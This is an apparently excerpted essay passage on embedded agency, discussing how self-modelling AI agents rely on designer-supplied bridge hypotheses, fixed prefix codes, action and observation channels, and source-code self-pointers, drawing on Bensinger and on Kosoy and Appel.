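Even an agent with very detailed knowledge of itself still needs a bridge hypothesis. Bensinger imagines an AI that examines its own transistors under a microscope and sees that each has a positive or a negative voltage. It then only has to find out whether a positive voltage corresponds to a 1 or a 0 in its own data. But it can ask this question only because it was designed to treat certain 1s and 0s as its data. Similarly, the robot arm that learned its own shape relied on its researchers to tell it which pixels were the arm.

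The self-predicting agents of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treat a possible universe as a program that produces a string of bits. The designers fix a code for reading the string, and no symbol in the code is the beginning of another. For example, if 0 means "stay", 10 means "left" and 11 means "right", the string 10011 can only mean left, stay, right. The agent can learn which universe produces the string, but the designers give it the code and the assumption that the string is its own history in advance.

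Kosoy and Appel fix the sets of actions and observations before defining anything else. They also give the agent a computer for running experiments and a rule for what the results show about programs. A sensor connected in a way the designers never listed would therefore cause problems here too.

The source code in their theory is also a hard-coded self-pointer, but it refers to a program rather than a machine. It stays correct when the program moves to new hardware, but a mistake in it could be as hard to correct as a mistake in "I am unit 0417". If the designers give the agent an outdated copy of its code, the agent will search the world for the outdated program.

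Designers also can't count on the agent to discover the other way of thinking by itself. According to Kosoy and Appel, a highly intelligent agent that starts with fixed channels gives little initial weight to the idea that it is a program running somewhere in the physical world, while their own agent gives little weight to the idea of fixed channels. Either agent would need a lot of data to adopt the other view.
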